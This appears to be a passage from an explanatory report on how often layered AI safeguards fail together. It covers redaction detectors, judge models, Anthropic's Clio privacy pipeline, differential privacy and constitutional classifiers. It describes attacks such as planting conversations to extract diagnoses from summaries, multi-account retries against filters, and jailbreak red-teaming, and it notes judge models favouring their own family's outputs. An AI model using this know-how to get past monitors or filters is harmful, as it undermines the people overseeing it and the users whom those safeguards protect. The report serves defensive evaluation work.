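Here a1 and a2 are the two accuracies. Two detectors that are each right 98% of the time would agree on 96.08% of cases if their errors were independent. If they agree on 97.26% instead, their error consistency is 0.30. When two layers have equal miss rates, error consistency equals φ.

The paper's own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option. For yes-or-no decisions, it reduces to error consistency. Across 130 models, CAPA was higher among more capable models, even though the comparison included only models from different developers. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

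In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from differences in how models generate text, which they inferred from the output alone. They collected about 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then compared the answers with a compression program. Two texts compress better together when they share patterns. They also repeated the comparison on scrambled text to remove the part of the result that depended only on which characters the answers contained.

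Tieman and Markou then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other tests. They corrected for accuracy using each pair's error rates and how often the other 36 models chose each question's wrong answers. On all ten tests, pairs whose generated text differed more shared fewer failures. The average correlation was −0.22 after further adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Comparing generated text might help someone shortlist models for a second layer, but the association is weak, and they have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

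Multiple-choice results may not carry over to redaction or filtering. A test question offers tempting wrong answers, which can draw many models to the same one. A detector can miss a name in only one way, so any two detectors that both miss it would score 100% on Kim and colleagues' measure, regardless of how often both miss. Models also get a far larger share of test questions wrong than the 1% or 2% of identifiers that a good redaction model misses, and rare errors may overlap more or less than common ones.

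Experiments with judge models, which decide whether a text or action is acceptable, test something closer to what a safeguard does. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, mostly asked judges how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Yang tested judges and fixed rules on 560 AI-agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked, such as deleting a production database. The table gives the average or median correlations from these studies, along with a φ for redaction calculated from Burkin's recall figures. The last column applies each φ to two layers that each miss 2%.

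| Layers compared | φ | Both miss, if each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.14% |
| Pairs of language-model judges (Yang) | 0.43 | 0.88% |
| Nine judges from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 0.80% |
| A language model and a clinical name detector (Burkin) | 0.11 | 0.26% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.18% |
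| Fixed rules and a language-model judge (Yang) | 0.014 | 0.07% |

The last column is only illustrative, because nearly all of these layers had error rates well above 2%. Still, it is fairly clear that large language models tend to fail together, while layers that work differently share far fewer errors. In Burkin's development notes, the language model missed 4.4% of identifiers, the clinical name detector missed 13.0%, and both missed 1.3%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 0.6%. The name detector recovered 19 of the 23 places that the language model missed.

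Other work suggests that some errors are particular to a model or method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that rule-based, trained and generative detectors of personal details fail in different ways on the same text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) that some safety failures are specific to a single training run, even among models trained on the same data in the same way.

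### Three ways that errors coincide

**Two safeguards can miss the same things.** *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, considered 11 types of sensitive detail. Four widely used detectors, two from Microsoft and one each from Google and Amazon, all lacked a category for the same seven types, so running all four would leave those details in place.

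Hospitals' local jargon causes a similar problem. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) reports that every kind of system tested had trouble with identifiers such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital. These accounted for 61 of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed. Naming four kinds of local identifier in the instructions recovered 48 of the 61. The common cause was an omission in the instructions, so adding a second model with the same instructions would probably have helped less than adding a paragraph to them.

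Correlated errors can be harder to fix when they come from training data. *Behind the Mask* (2022) found significant differences in how well off-the-shelf masking tools recognised names from different groups, especially names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people. If two tools share this weakness, the second will give the least protection to the people whose names the first misses. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an input filter and an output filter fail together when neither can read the language being used.

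**A safeguard can fail on the same inputs that make the protected model misbehave.** Suppose a chatbot would answer 5% of dangerous requests if it had no filter, and a filter misses 2% of them. If these failures are independent, 0.1% of dangerous requests get a harmful answer. If the failures have a correlation (φ) of 0.3, about 1.0% do. The filter still catches 98% of all dangerous requests, but only about 80% of those the chatbot would answer. The harm depends on the second figure, so a developer needs to test the filter on those requests in particular.

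One cause of correlated errors is that some safeguards rely on the protected model's own internal signals. An input that disturbs the model's normal behaviour can disturb those signals too. Some requests are also harder for every layer, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this explained much of the association between the safeguards they tested. A dataset makes no errors of its own, but redaction has a similar problem because rare surnames are both hard to detect and revealing.

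**A reviewer model can approve text because a model from its own family wrote it.** A family is a group of related models from one developer. Suppose a model summarises the home-visit note and keeps "the only vet on the island" because it treats a job as harmless. A related model that checks the summary may make the same judgement. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

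For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Hiding which model wrote an answer may not help much. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that this removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

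The evidence on favouritism is mixed, however. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies confused favouritism with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges being more lenient towards models from their own family. Burkin's language model made the opposite error, rejecting a quarter of the correct findings it had made earlier. When an auditor model flags nothing, as happened in Anthropic's chain of models for studying private conversations, the text may have no problems, or the auditor may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it.

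### Different developers, fixed rules and human reviewers

Using a safeguard model from a different developer is an easy way to reduce correlated errors, but the benefit varies. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Google models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Even in that study, 21 judges provided only as much information as 2.6 independent votes.

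Adding a less capable model may increase independence, as the 0.07 in the table suggests, but it can also add errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three leading models from different developers reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of 11 models reached 91.5%. A safeguard in which any layer can block a case doesn't depend on a majority, so a weaker layer can improve it by catching cases the others miss. However, any layer's false alarms will also block cases.

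Pairing fixed rules with a judge gave the best results in Yang's study. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that needed blocking and the judge missed 10.5%, but they missed only 1.3% in common, about what would be expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% in common. The intervals were too wide to establish that the rules' errors were independent of the judges'. The rules also missed 52.9% of cases in a new set, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure, which the rules did not target. No one deliberately tried to evade the rules, and an attacker who knows them can find actions they don't cover.

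An independent layer is useful only if it catches something the other layers miss. In Burkin's test, pattern rules added no measurable recall to the language model, probably because the model already caught identifiers with a regular format. Yang found that an extra pack of cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting cases sent for human review as misses. But the pack stopped none of the cases that any group of three judges had let through, so testing the rules alone would have overstated its benefit to the combined system.

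Human reviewers judge differently from software and may notice an indirect identifier that the software has no category for. Kohli's comparison gives some evidence that their errors are more independent than those of models. A panel of n judges has n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) effective votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors, so nine judges with a φ of 0.391 have about 2.2. Across three datasets, models had 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes and human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8. The human figures may be too high because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people made would not count as an error.

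People and models miss different identifiers. Palacios and colleagues' models removed 414 details that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers. The 49 came from the ten notes with the largest disagreements, so the proportion of real identifiers among the rest could be lower.

The benefit also depends on which cases reach a person. GPT-5.5, one of Yang's judges, let 8 of the 560 actions through and sent another 47 for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47, about 2.3% if they stop 90% of them, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. No reviewer would see the 8 it let through, so reviewing only flagged cases does not address a blind spot that all the models share. Reading a random sample of the cases they passed can reveal it.

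For redaction, a different kind of detector looks like a better first addition than a second large language model. Human reviewers could then spend much of their time on a random sample of the output. This evidence comes from only a few studies, so before relying on it, an organisation should measure how much the errors overlap in its own system.

### Measuring φ on one's own data

A tester needs a set of labelled cases from the organisation's own documents and must run both layers on all of them. Giving the second layer only the cases that the first one missed would yield the joint miss rate, but not φ. Suppose the set contains 10,000 identifiers:

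| | Second layer misses | Second layer catches |
|---|---|---|
| First layer misses | 63 | 137 |
| First layer catches | 137 | 9,663 |

Call the top row a and b and the bottom row c and d. Then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This gives φ = (63 × 9,663 − 137 × 137) / (200 × 9,800), or 0.30. The joint miss rate, 63 in 10,000, is more useful for estimating leaks, while φ is better for comparing pairs of layers with different miss rates.

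A substantial correlation can go undetected in a small sample. If two layers each miss 20 of 1,000 identifiers and no identifier is missed by both, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 0.3% for the joint miss rate, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.13. Because misses cluster within notes, the tester should calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole notes.

When both layers and the annotators miss an identifier, the table omits it, so the measured φ is too low.

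Calculating φ separately for each type of document and identifier can also help show why the layers' errors are correlated. If the correlation disappears within types, the layers probably struggle with the same difficult material, such as bad scans, and improving that material may help more than changing the model. Yang couldn't settle how much of the correlation between judges came from difficulty, because the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

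An organisation can test a reviewer for favouritism by having models from several families write texts, planting the same faults in each, and giving every text to every reviewer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a similar design, in which every judge scores every source, and stresses the need to adjust for quality. Planting the same faults makes the texts easier to compare. If a reviewer misses more faults in its own family's texts than other reviewers miss in the same texts, the organisation should choose a reviewer from another family.

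The tester should record the exact version of every model. A provider ran 50 of Yang's 112 batches for one judge on a different model version from the rest, and for 36 of those 50, the only trace was in a field recorded with each call. A final test should run the layers in their real order, because the first layer's placeholders may change what the second one catches.

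## Anthropic's chain of models for studying private conversations

Anthropic uses a chain of Claude models to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Each layer should remove private details that earlier layers left in, so the protection depends heavily on whether the layers miss the same details. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the original system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights.

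### From a conversation to a summary

Suppose the patient in the invented home-visit note asks Claude, "I was the only vet on our island until last spring. Can I take this painkiller with my Parkinson's tablets?" The system would process her question in five steps:

1. A small Claude model describes the conversation in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. It might write, "The user asked whether a painkiller is safe with Parkinson's medication." This step should catch names, addresses and the remark about the island.
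2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings into clusters. Her question might join others about combining medicines. Clustering removes nothing by itself, but later steps work on groups instead of single conversations.
3. Software drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This should catch topics that only a handful of people discuss, even if no model recognises them as private.
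4. A larger Claude model reads up to 50 descriptions from the cluster and 50 from nearby clusters, then writes a title and a short summary. It should leave out anything that appears in only one or two descriptions.
5. An auditor model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). The system removes clusters rated 1 or 2, which should catch whatever the earlier steps missed.

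Analysts see the titles, summaries and counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than paying people to read them.

The minimum cluster size is the only one of these protections that doesn't depend on a model's judgement of what is private. The others rely on related models following similar instructions, so they may miss the same private information.

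Anthropic also uses the system to find people who break its rules. Those runs skip the size minimum and the auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The privacy tests therefore don't apply to these runs, which rely mainly on access controls to protect privacy.

### The 2024 privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues used 5,000 conversations to measure how much private information remained at three points in the chain. They had a model rate the text on the auditor's scale and counted ratings of 1 and 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the descriptions. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

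By this measure, the first step removed about 85% of the private material. The result for the final summaries is encouraging too, but it rests on few cases. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, there were only about 50 of them. The rule of three then allows up to 6% of clusters to contain private information. (The paper elsewhere lists 25,000 conversations for this test, which would lower the limit to 1.2%.)

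The auditor that did the measuring was also a model, so Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 cluster summaries. They had inserted fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into about half of them. The auditor classified 98% of the summaries correctly, which leaves about 25 errors. If every error was a failure to detect private details, the auditor missed about 4% of the summaries that contained them.

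This is a good score on details of that kind, but it doesn't show whether the auditor would notice a private fact with no name attached. The main test also didn't show how useful the auditor is as a last layer, because it found no summaries that needed removing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that personal information might survive several stages if their failures were correlated. The covariance term in the joint miss formula represents this correlation.

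### Measuring leaks with planted strings

A tester who plants the private details knows what to look for in the output and doesn't need a model to decide what counts as a leak. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) applies this idea to cluster summaries. The benchmark contains 3,000 synthetic conversations, about 60% of which include an invented email address, telephone number, street address or unusual phrase. Security researchers call such planted strings canaries. A canary that appears word for word in a published summary counts as a leak.

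Mehta first used a deliberately careless summariser that quoted examples from each cluster. It leaked at least one canary, or planted string, in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96%), but only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8%). The 96% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish the summaries, and the 2.8% to a user wondering about their own conversation.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran pattern-based redaction on the remaining summaries. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The redaction patterns included the format of the canaries, so the result is probably too favourable. Finding no leaks in 32 clusters is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 9%.

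Clio's summariser doesn't quote conversations, so the 96% is not an estimate of its leak rate, but the method is still useful for a system of this kind. Anthropic could run invented conversations with planted details through a test copy of Clio and search for those details after each layer. This would measure each layer's recall and show which details got past all of them. The testers would need to plant facts as well as strings, since a summary can reveal a diagnosis in different words.

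### An outside test with a deliberate attacker

An attacker can also try to make the layers fail. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) simulated an attacker who adds conversations to the collection before the system analyses it, then reads the published summaries to learn another user's diagnosis. They attacked a copy they built from the published description, not Anthropic's live system. Kairouz also worked on Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

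In each trial, the researchers mixed one invented medical conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They repeated this for 100 invented patients. They assumed that the attacker:

- knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases
- knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size
- can use several accounts to add conversations, all of which enter the analysis
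- can read the cluster summaries.

The patient's conversation was also always in the data. In the first version of the paper, published in March 2026, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases with Claude models in the chain. A model that guessed from the patient's age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%. With three other families of models in the chain, the attacker succeeded in 42% to 81% of cases.

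The 39% includes correct guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summaries revealed nothing. If those guesses were right 22% of the time, the summaries revealed the diagnosis in about 22 of the 100 cases and the attacker guessed the other 17 correctly. When the attacker answered only on the basis of a summary, every answer was correct. The leaks are therefore more serious than a small rise in average accuracy suggests, because the attacker can tell which diagnoses to trust.

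Part of the problem arose before the attacker had any influence. Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic originally used for the first step, included the disease in 49% of its descriptions of these medical conversations and the patient's gender in 53%. The 2024 test found private information in only 1.5% of descriptions, but it counted only details that could identify someone. A disease by itself usually doesn't identify anyone, and a description of a medical conversation would be nearly useless without it.

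The auditor missed these leaks too. When the researchers gave it 205 summaries from which the attacker had extracted the diagnosis, 35 of them from the chain with Claude models, it flagged none and gave more than half the top privacy rating. It explained that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information.

Those ratings are defensible if the reader knows nothing else, because thousands of people might share an age, a gender and an illness, but the attacker already has a particular person in mind. The auditor has no information about what a summary's readers already know, so its 98% accuracy on inserted names and addresses did not carry over to this test.

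The attack was much less effective on larger collections. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, guessing alone was right 50% of the time. With Claude models, the attack succeeded in 63% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 54% among 10,000 and 52% among 100,000. At the largest size, it extracted the diagnosis from only two of the 100 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few successes are a serious breach, because privacy should protect every user, not just the average one. That standard is reasonable for a system described as privacy-preserving, but the average also matters for judging how much harm to expect. Anthropic's recent studies each used about 250,000 conversations, more than the largest collection tested.

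*Research highlight*, a blog post by Ted, an independent privacy consultant, points out that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against people who can add their own records. For example, if one person controls 49 of the records in a group of 50, the group size does not protect the remaining record. Ted also suggests that Clio might not have needed stronger protection in practice, since Anthropic sampled the conversations and was not sharing the data publicly, but criticizes the 2024 paper for not basing its privacy claims on those facts.

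### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College audit

In August 2026, Anthropic began sharing much more of the output. Anthropic (2026) announced that research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The researchers saw only the clusters and counts, never the conversations. Anthropic then published those clusters and counts for anyone to download, so the defence that the data stays inside the company no longer applies to them.

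Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out a threat model, a statement of whom the system should protect against and what counts as a failure. The threat model draws on draft European criteria for anonymity and on the British idea of a motivated intruder, a competent person who wants to identify someone and uses publicly available resources. Anthropic assumes the intruder also has the best AI models and knows how the system works.

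Under the threat model, an attack succeeds if it names a user, reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, exposes a small group such as a local congregation, or links an organisation to an unannounced plan. Narrowing a cluster to a few real candidates can also be enough, depending on the topic. For example, a list of 20 people who might be planning to leave their partners is a greater concern than a list of 20 who might like swimming.

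Anthropic considered whether an outsider could plant conversations and judged this "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past the auditor and human reviewers.

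Random sampling is probably the strongest part of this argument. If a study sampled 1% of conversations, each one would have a 1% chance of being included, however many others the attacker planted. But if someone discussed the same illness in 20 conversations, the chance that at least one was sampled would be about 18%.

Keeping the dates and questions secret is a weaker defence now that outsiders help design the studies. Annamalai and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know enough to plant conversations at the right time. They also note that malicious users reportedly already send large volumes of automated traffic to Claude. Anthropic reviews researchers' questions and tries them on WildChat first, which makes it harder to ask a question designed to expose someone but does not stop a person who knows about a legitimate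 study from planting conversations.

Anthropic's staff also read every cluster title and description before sharing them. They changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, and Anthropic says this was because some explained how to get around its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't report how many privacy problems the reviewers found, so what share they caught is unknown. They would probably notice a name, but they might see nothing wrong with a summary that contains neither an age nor a gender, and most of the leaking summaries in one version of the outside test contained neither.

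Anthropic also gave the clusters and threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. It identified no users and found no violation of the threat model.

This is useful evidence that a skilled outsider would struggle to identify someone from these clusters. It is stronger than the 2024 test in one respect, because the team could combine the clusters with other sources instead of rating each summary alone. But a failed attempt doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. The audit also didn't test whether planted conversations would work, because Anthropic had already produced the clusters when the team received them. It therefore doesn't contradict the outside test, which examined a different attacker.

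The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained wording distinctive to that project. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. Still, the wording had passed every safeguard, including human review. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, change how Claude writes the descriptions, and run the team's linking method on future releases.

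### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy places on any one record's influence holds whatever the reader already knows. Let M be the program that produces the output, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every possible set of outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

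A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance, often one in 100,000 or less, for outcomes that break the limit set by ε.

Adding random noise to a count can provide this guarantee. Suppose 40 conversations mention asthma, including Marta's, so the count would be 39 without hers. The program adds a random whole number z, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), and publishes 43. The noise must have been 3 if her conversation was included and 4 if it was not. Noise of 3 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 4, and for any published number, the probabilities with and without her conversation differ by at most that factor.

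The next table shows what this means for a reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a given conversation is in the data. It leaves out δ.

| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Reader's belief can rise from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 25 | 72 billion | almost 100% |

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system like Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary.

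The summariser therefore never reads a conversation or a description of one. An attacker can't use a planted conversation to give it instructions, and a rare surname can't reach it unless the surname is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the models make mistakes, because it depends on the noise and the limit of five keywords, not on a model recognising private information.

The privacy guarantee covers only the published output, not the raw conversations on the company's servers. It also protects each conversation separately, and many people have hundreds. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 per conversation adds up to as much as 2, so including that person's conversations could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to 7.4.

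Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania, again with an attacker who knew five symptoms. The table gives the share of diagnoses the attacker got right with two of the four model families.

| System | Claude models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing without any summaries | 50% | 50% |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 47% | 48% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 53% | 83% |
| Clio | 63% | 93% |

At ε = 25, the attack did no better than guessing, and sometimes did worse because the noise could put an unrelated disease into a summary. The mathematical guarantee can't explain why the attack failed, since a factor of 72 billion rules out almost nothing. The protection probably came from the noise and the restricted keywords, and a cleverer attack might do better. At ε = 50, the attacker recovered many diagnoses from the Qwen version. Annamalai and colleagues chose these high values for comparison and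 say they would usually give too little protection for real use.

### How much usefulness the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that had no formal guarantee, using a large public collection of chatbot conversations. At their weakest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Adding up ε across the steps gives about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest, so even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee.

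The remaining summaries were not obviously worse. A judge model preferred Urania's summaries to those from the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because frequent keywords kept Urania's focused. But the preference doesn't mean much, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored how well the summaries described individual conversations.

Larger collections make strict privacy more practical, since the same amount of noise matters less in a larger count. An error of 25 is half the count for a cluster of 50 conversations but only 0.25% of a count of 10,000. Random sampling also helps, because a reader can't tell whether any given conversation was in the sample. If a study sampled 1% of conversations and analysed them with an ε of 1.6, the guarantee for each conversation in the full collection would strengthen to an ε of about 0.04.

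Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*. They published findings on about 800 clusters, from cartoon portraits to floor plans, without looking at any individual prompt or image. The noise prevented precise comparisons of the complexity of people's language across kinds of request, but the study shows that a company can get useful results at a setting hundreds of times stricter than those in the outside test.

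A cluster summary might mention several symptoms and medical tests without showing which tests went with which symptoms. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a table of artificial records that preserves such relationships under differential privacy. An analyst writes the questions in advance, and a model works out which attributes the table needs. On WildChat, a model using these tables answered factual questions more accurately than with the best earlier method, by 12.7 percentage points on average. It still had trouble with questions about long conversations that covered several topics.

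Rare events are hard to detect with every method of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. Differential privacy includes this limitation in its guarantee, which requires that any one conversation have little effect on the output.

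## Filters for dangerous requests, outputs and training data

A safety filter checks each request to a chatbot, each answer, or both. It is meant to find single cases of dangerous misuse, which cluster summaries can't do. The main difference from redaction is that some people look for requests or answers the filter will miss. Unlike a surname in a medical note, a person whose request is blocked can try again, so the average miss rate understates the risk from someone determined.

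### Repeated tries

If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 63% for 100 tries. At the other extreme, one dangerous request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. The average miss rate is still 1%, but repeating a request doesn't change the result. The middle row of the table is an invented case between these two.

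| How a 1% average miss rate arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has its own 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One request in 10 passes 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One request in 100 always passes, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real filters probably fall in between. A classifier usually gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked request unchanged rarely helps get it past a request filter. But the chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so an output filter may have new text to score.

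The bottom row is reassuring only if people keep repeating one request. Someone who tries 100 unrelated requests again has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. A request that always passes also keeps working for anyone who learns of it, until the developer fixes the filter. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a chatbot to answer most dangerous questions on a subject.

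Limiting the number of tries helps. If a provider closes an account after five blocked requests, a person with one account has about a 5% chance of getting a dangerous request past a filter that misses 1% of them. A person with 20 accounts gets 100 tries and a 63% chance. The provider also needs to be confident that the blocked requests were dangerous before closing an account, and usually most of them were not.

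### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, 100 of them dangerous. Its filter misses 5% of the dangerous requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 blocked requests are dangerous, so precision is just under 1%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are dangerous, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate:

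precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. Refusing one answer is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, but closing the account or calling the police after a single block would be a mistake about 99 times in 100.

Low base rates also make misses hard to count. An organisation that redacts documents can count misses in a random sample of its output, but here reviewers would have to read about 2 million allowed requests to find one of the five misses. Developers therefore have to estimate miss rates from requests that testers write, and those estimates depend on the testers' skill and how long they try.

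### How request and output classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. On 5,000 real conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the chatbot with the system took 23.7% more compute.

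A newer version is far cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe reads its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score.
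2. Software averages the scores over recent tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a block.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the answer so far together with the request. Some answers are recognisably harmful only next to the question.
4. Software combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the second model 45%. If the result is too high, the system refuses.

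The probe needs almost no extra compute because Claude has already computed the activations. By the paper's calculations for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The second model, which needs more compute, can then be reserved for the few exchanges that look suspicious. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics, such as biology.

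Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. For 10 million requests, that is 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals, compared with about 38,000 extra refusals at the 2025 rate.

The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is somewhat lower. But the mistakes are probably spread unevenly, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biology and chemistry made up 1% of requests but nearly all the refusals, about 5% of requests in those fields would be refused.

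Anthropic paid outside testers to attack this system and three earlier ones. In the table, a failure means that one method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Refusals on live traffic | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
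| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The newest system is clearly cheaper to run. It adds less than 1% to the chatbot's running cost, if the system in the first row added about as much as the 2025 system did.

The evidence on misses is weaker because it rests on few failures. At the first system's failure rate, the testers would have found about four failures in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newest system may therefore be no safer than the first. The results for the three later systems combined are better evidence of progress, with 8 failures compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. But attempts by the same person are not independent, and the test questions and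 payments changed between rounds.

In about 1,700 hours, no tester found a universal jailbreak against the newest system, meaning one that gets it to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Testers in the paid programme found none against the third system either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the newest system therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak that longer or different testing could find.

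Cunningham and colleagues also measured misses on a fixed collection of about 7,000 past attacks. A probe alone missed about 1.4% of them, and combining it with the Haiku classifier did better than either alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's scores than those of another classifier did, which fits the earlier evidence that safeguards that work differently are less likely to miss the same attacks. Testers had developed these attacks against other systems, so attackers who adapt to the new one would probably get more through.

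### Guards and the user's language

A filter's error rates can depend on the language people write in. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured this for guards that supervise AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The guard reads the user's instruction and the agent's work so far, then decides whether to allow the next action.

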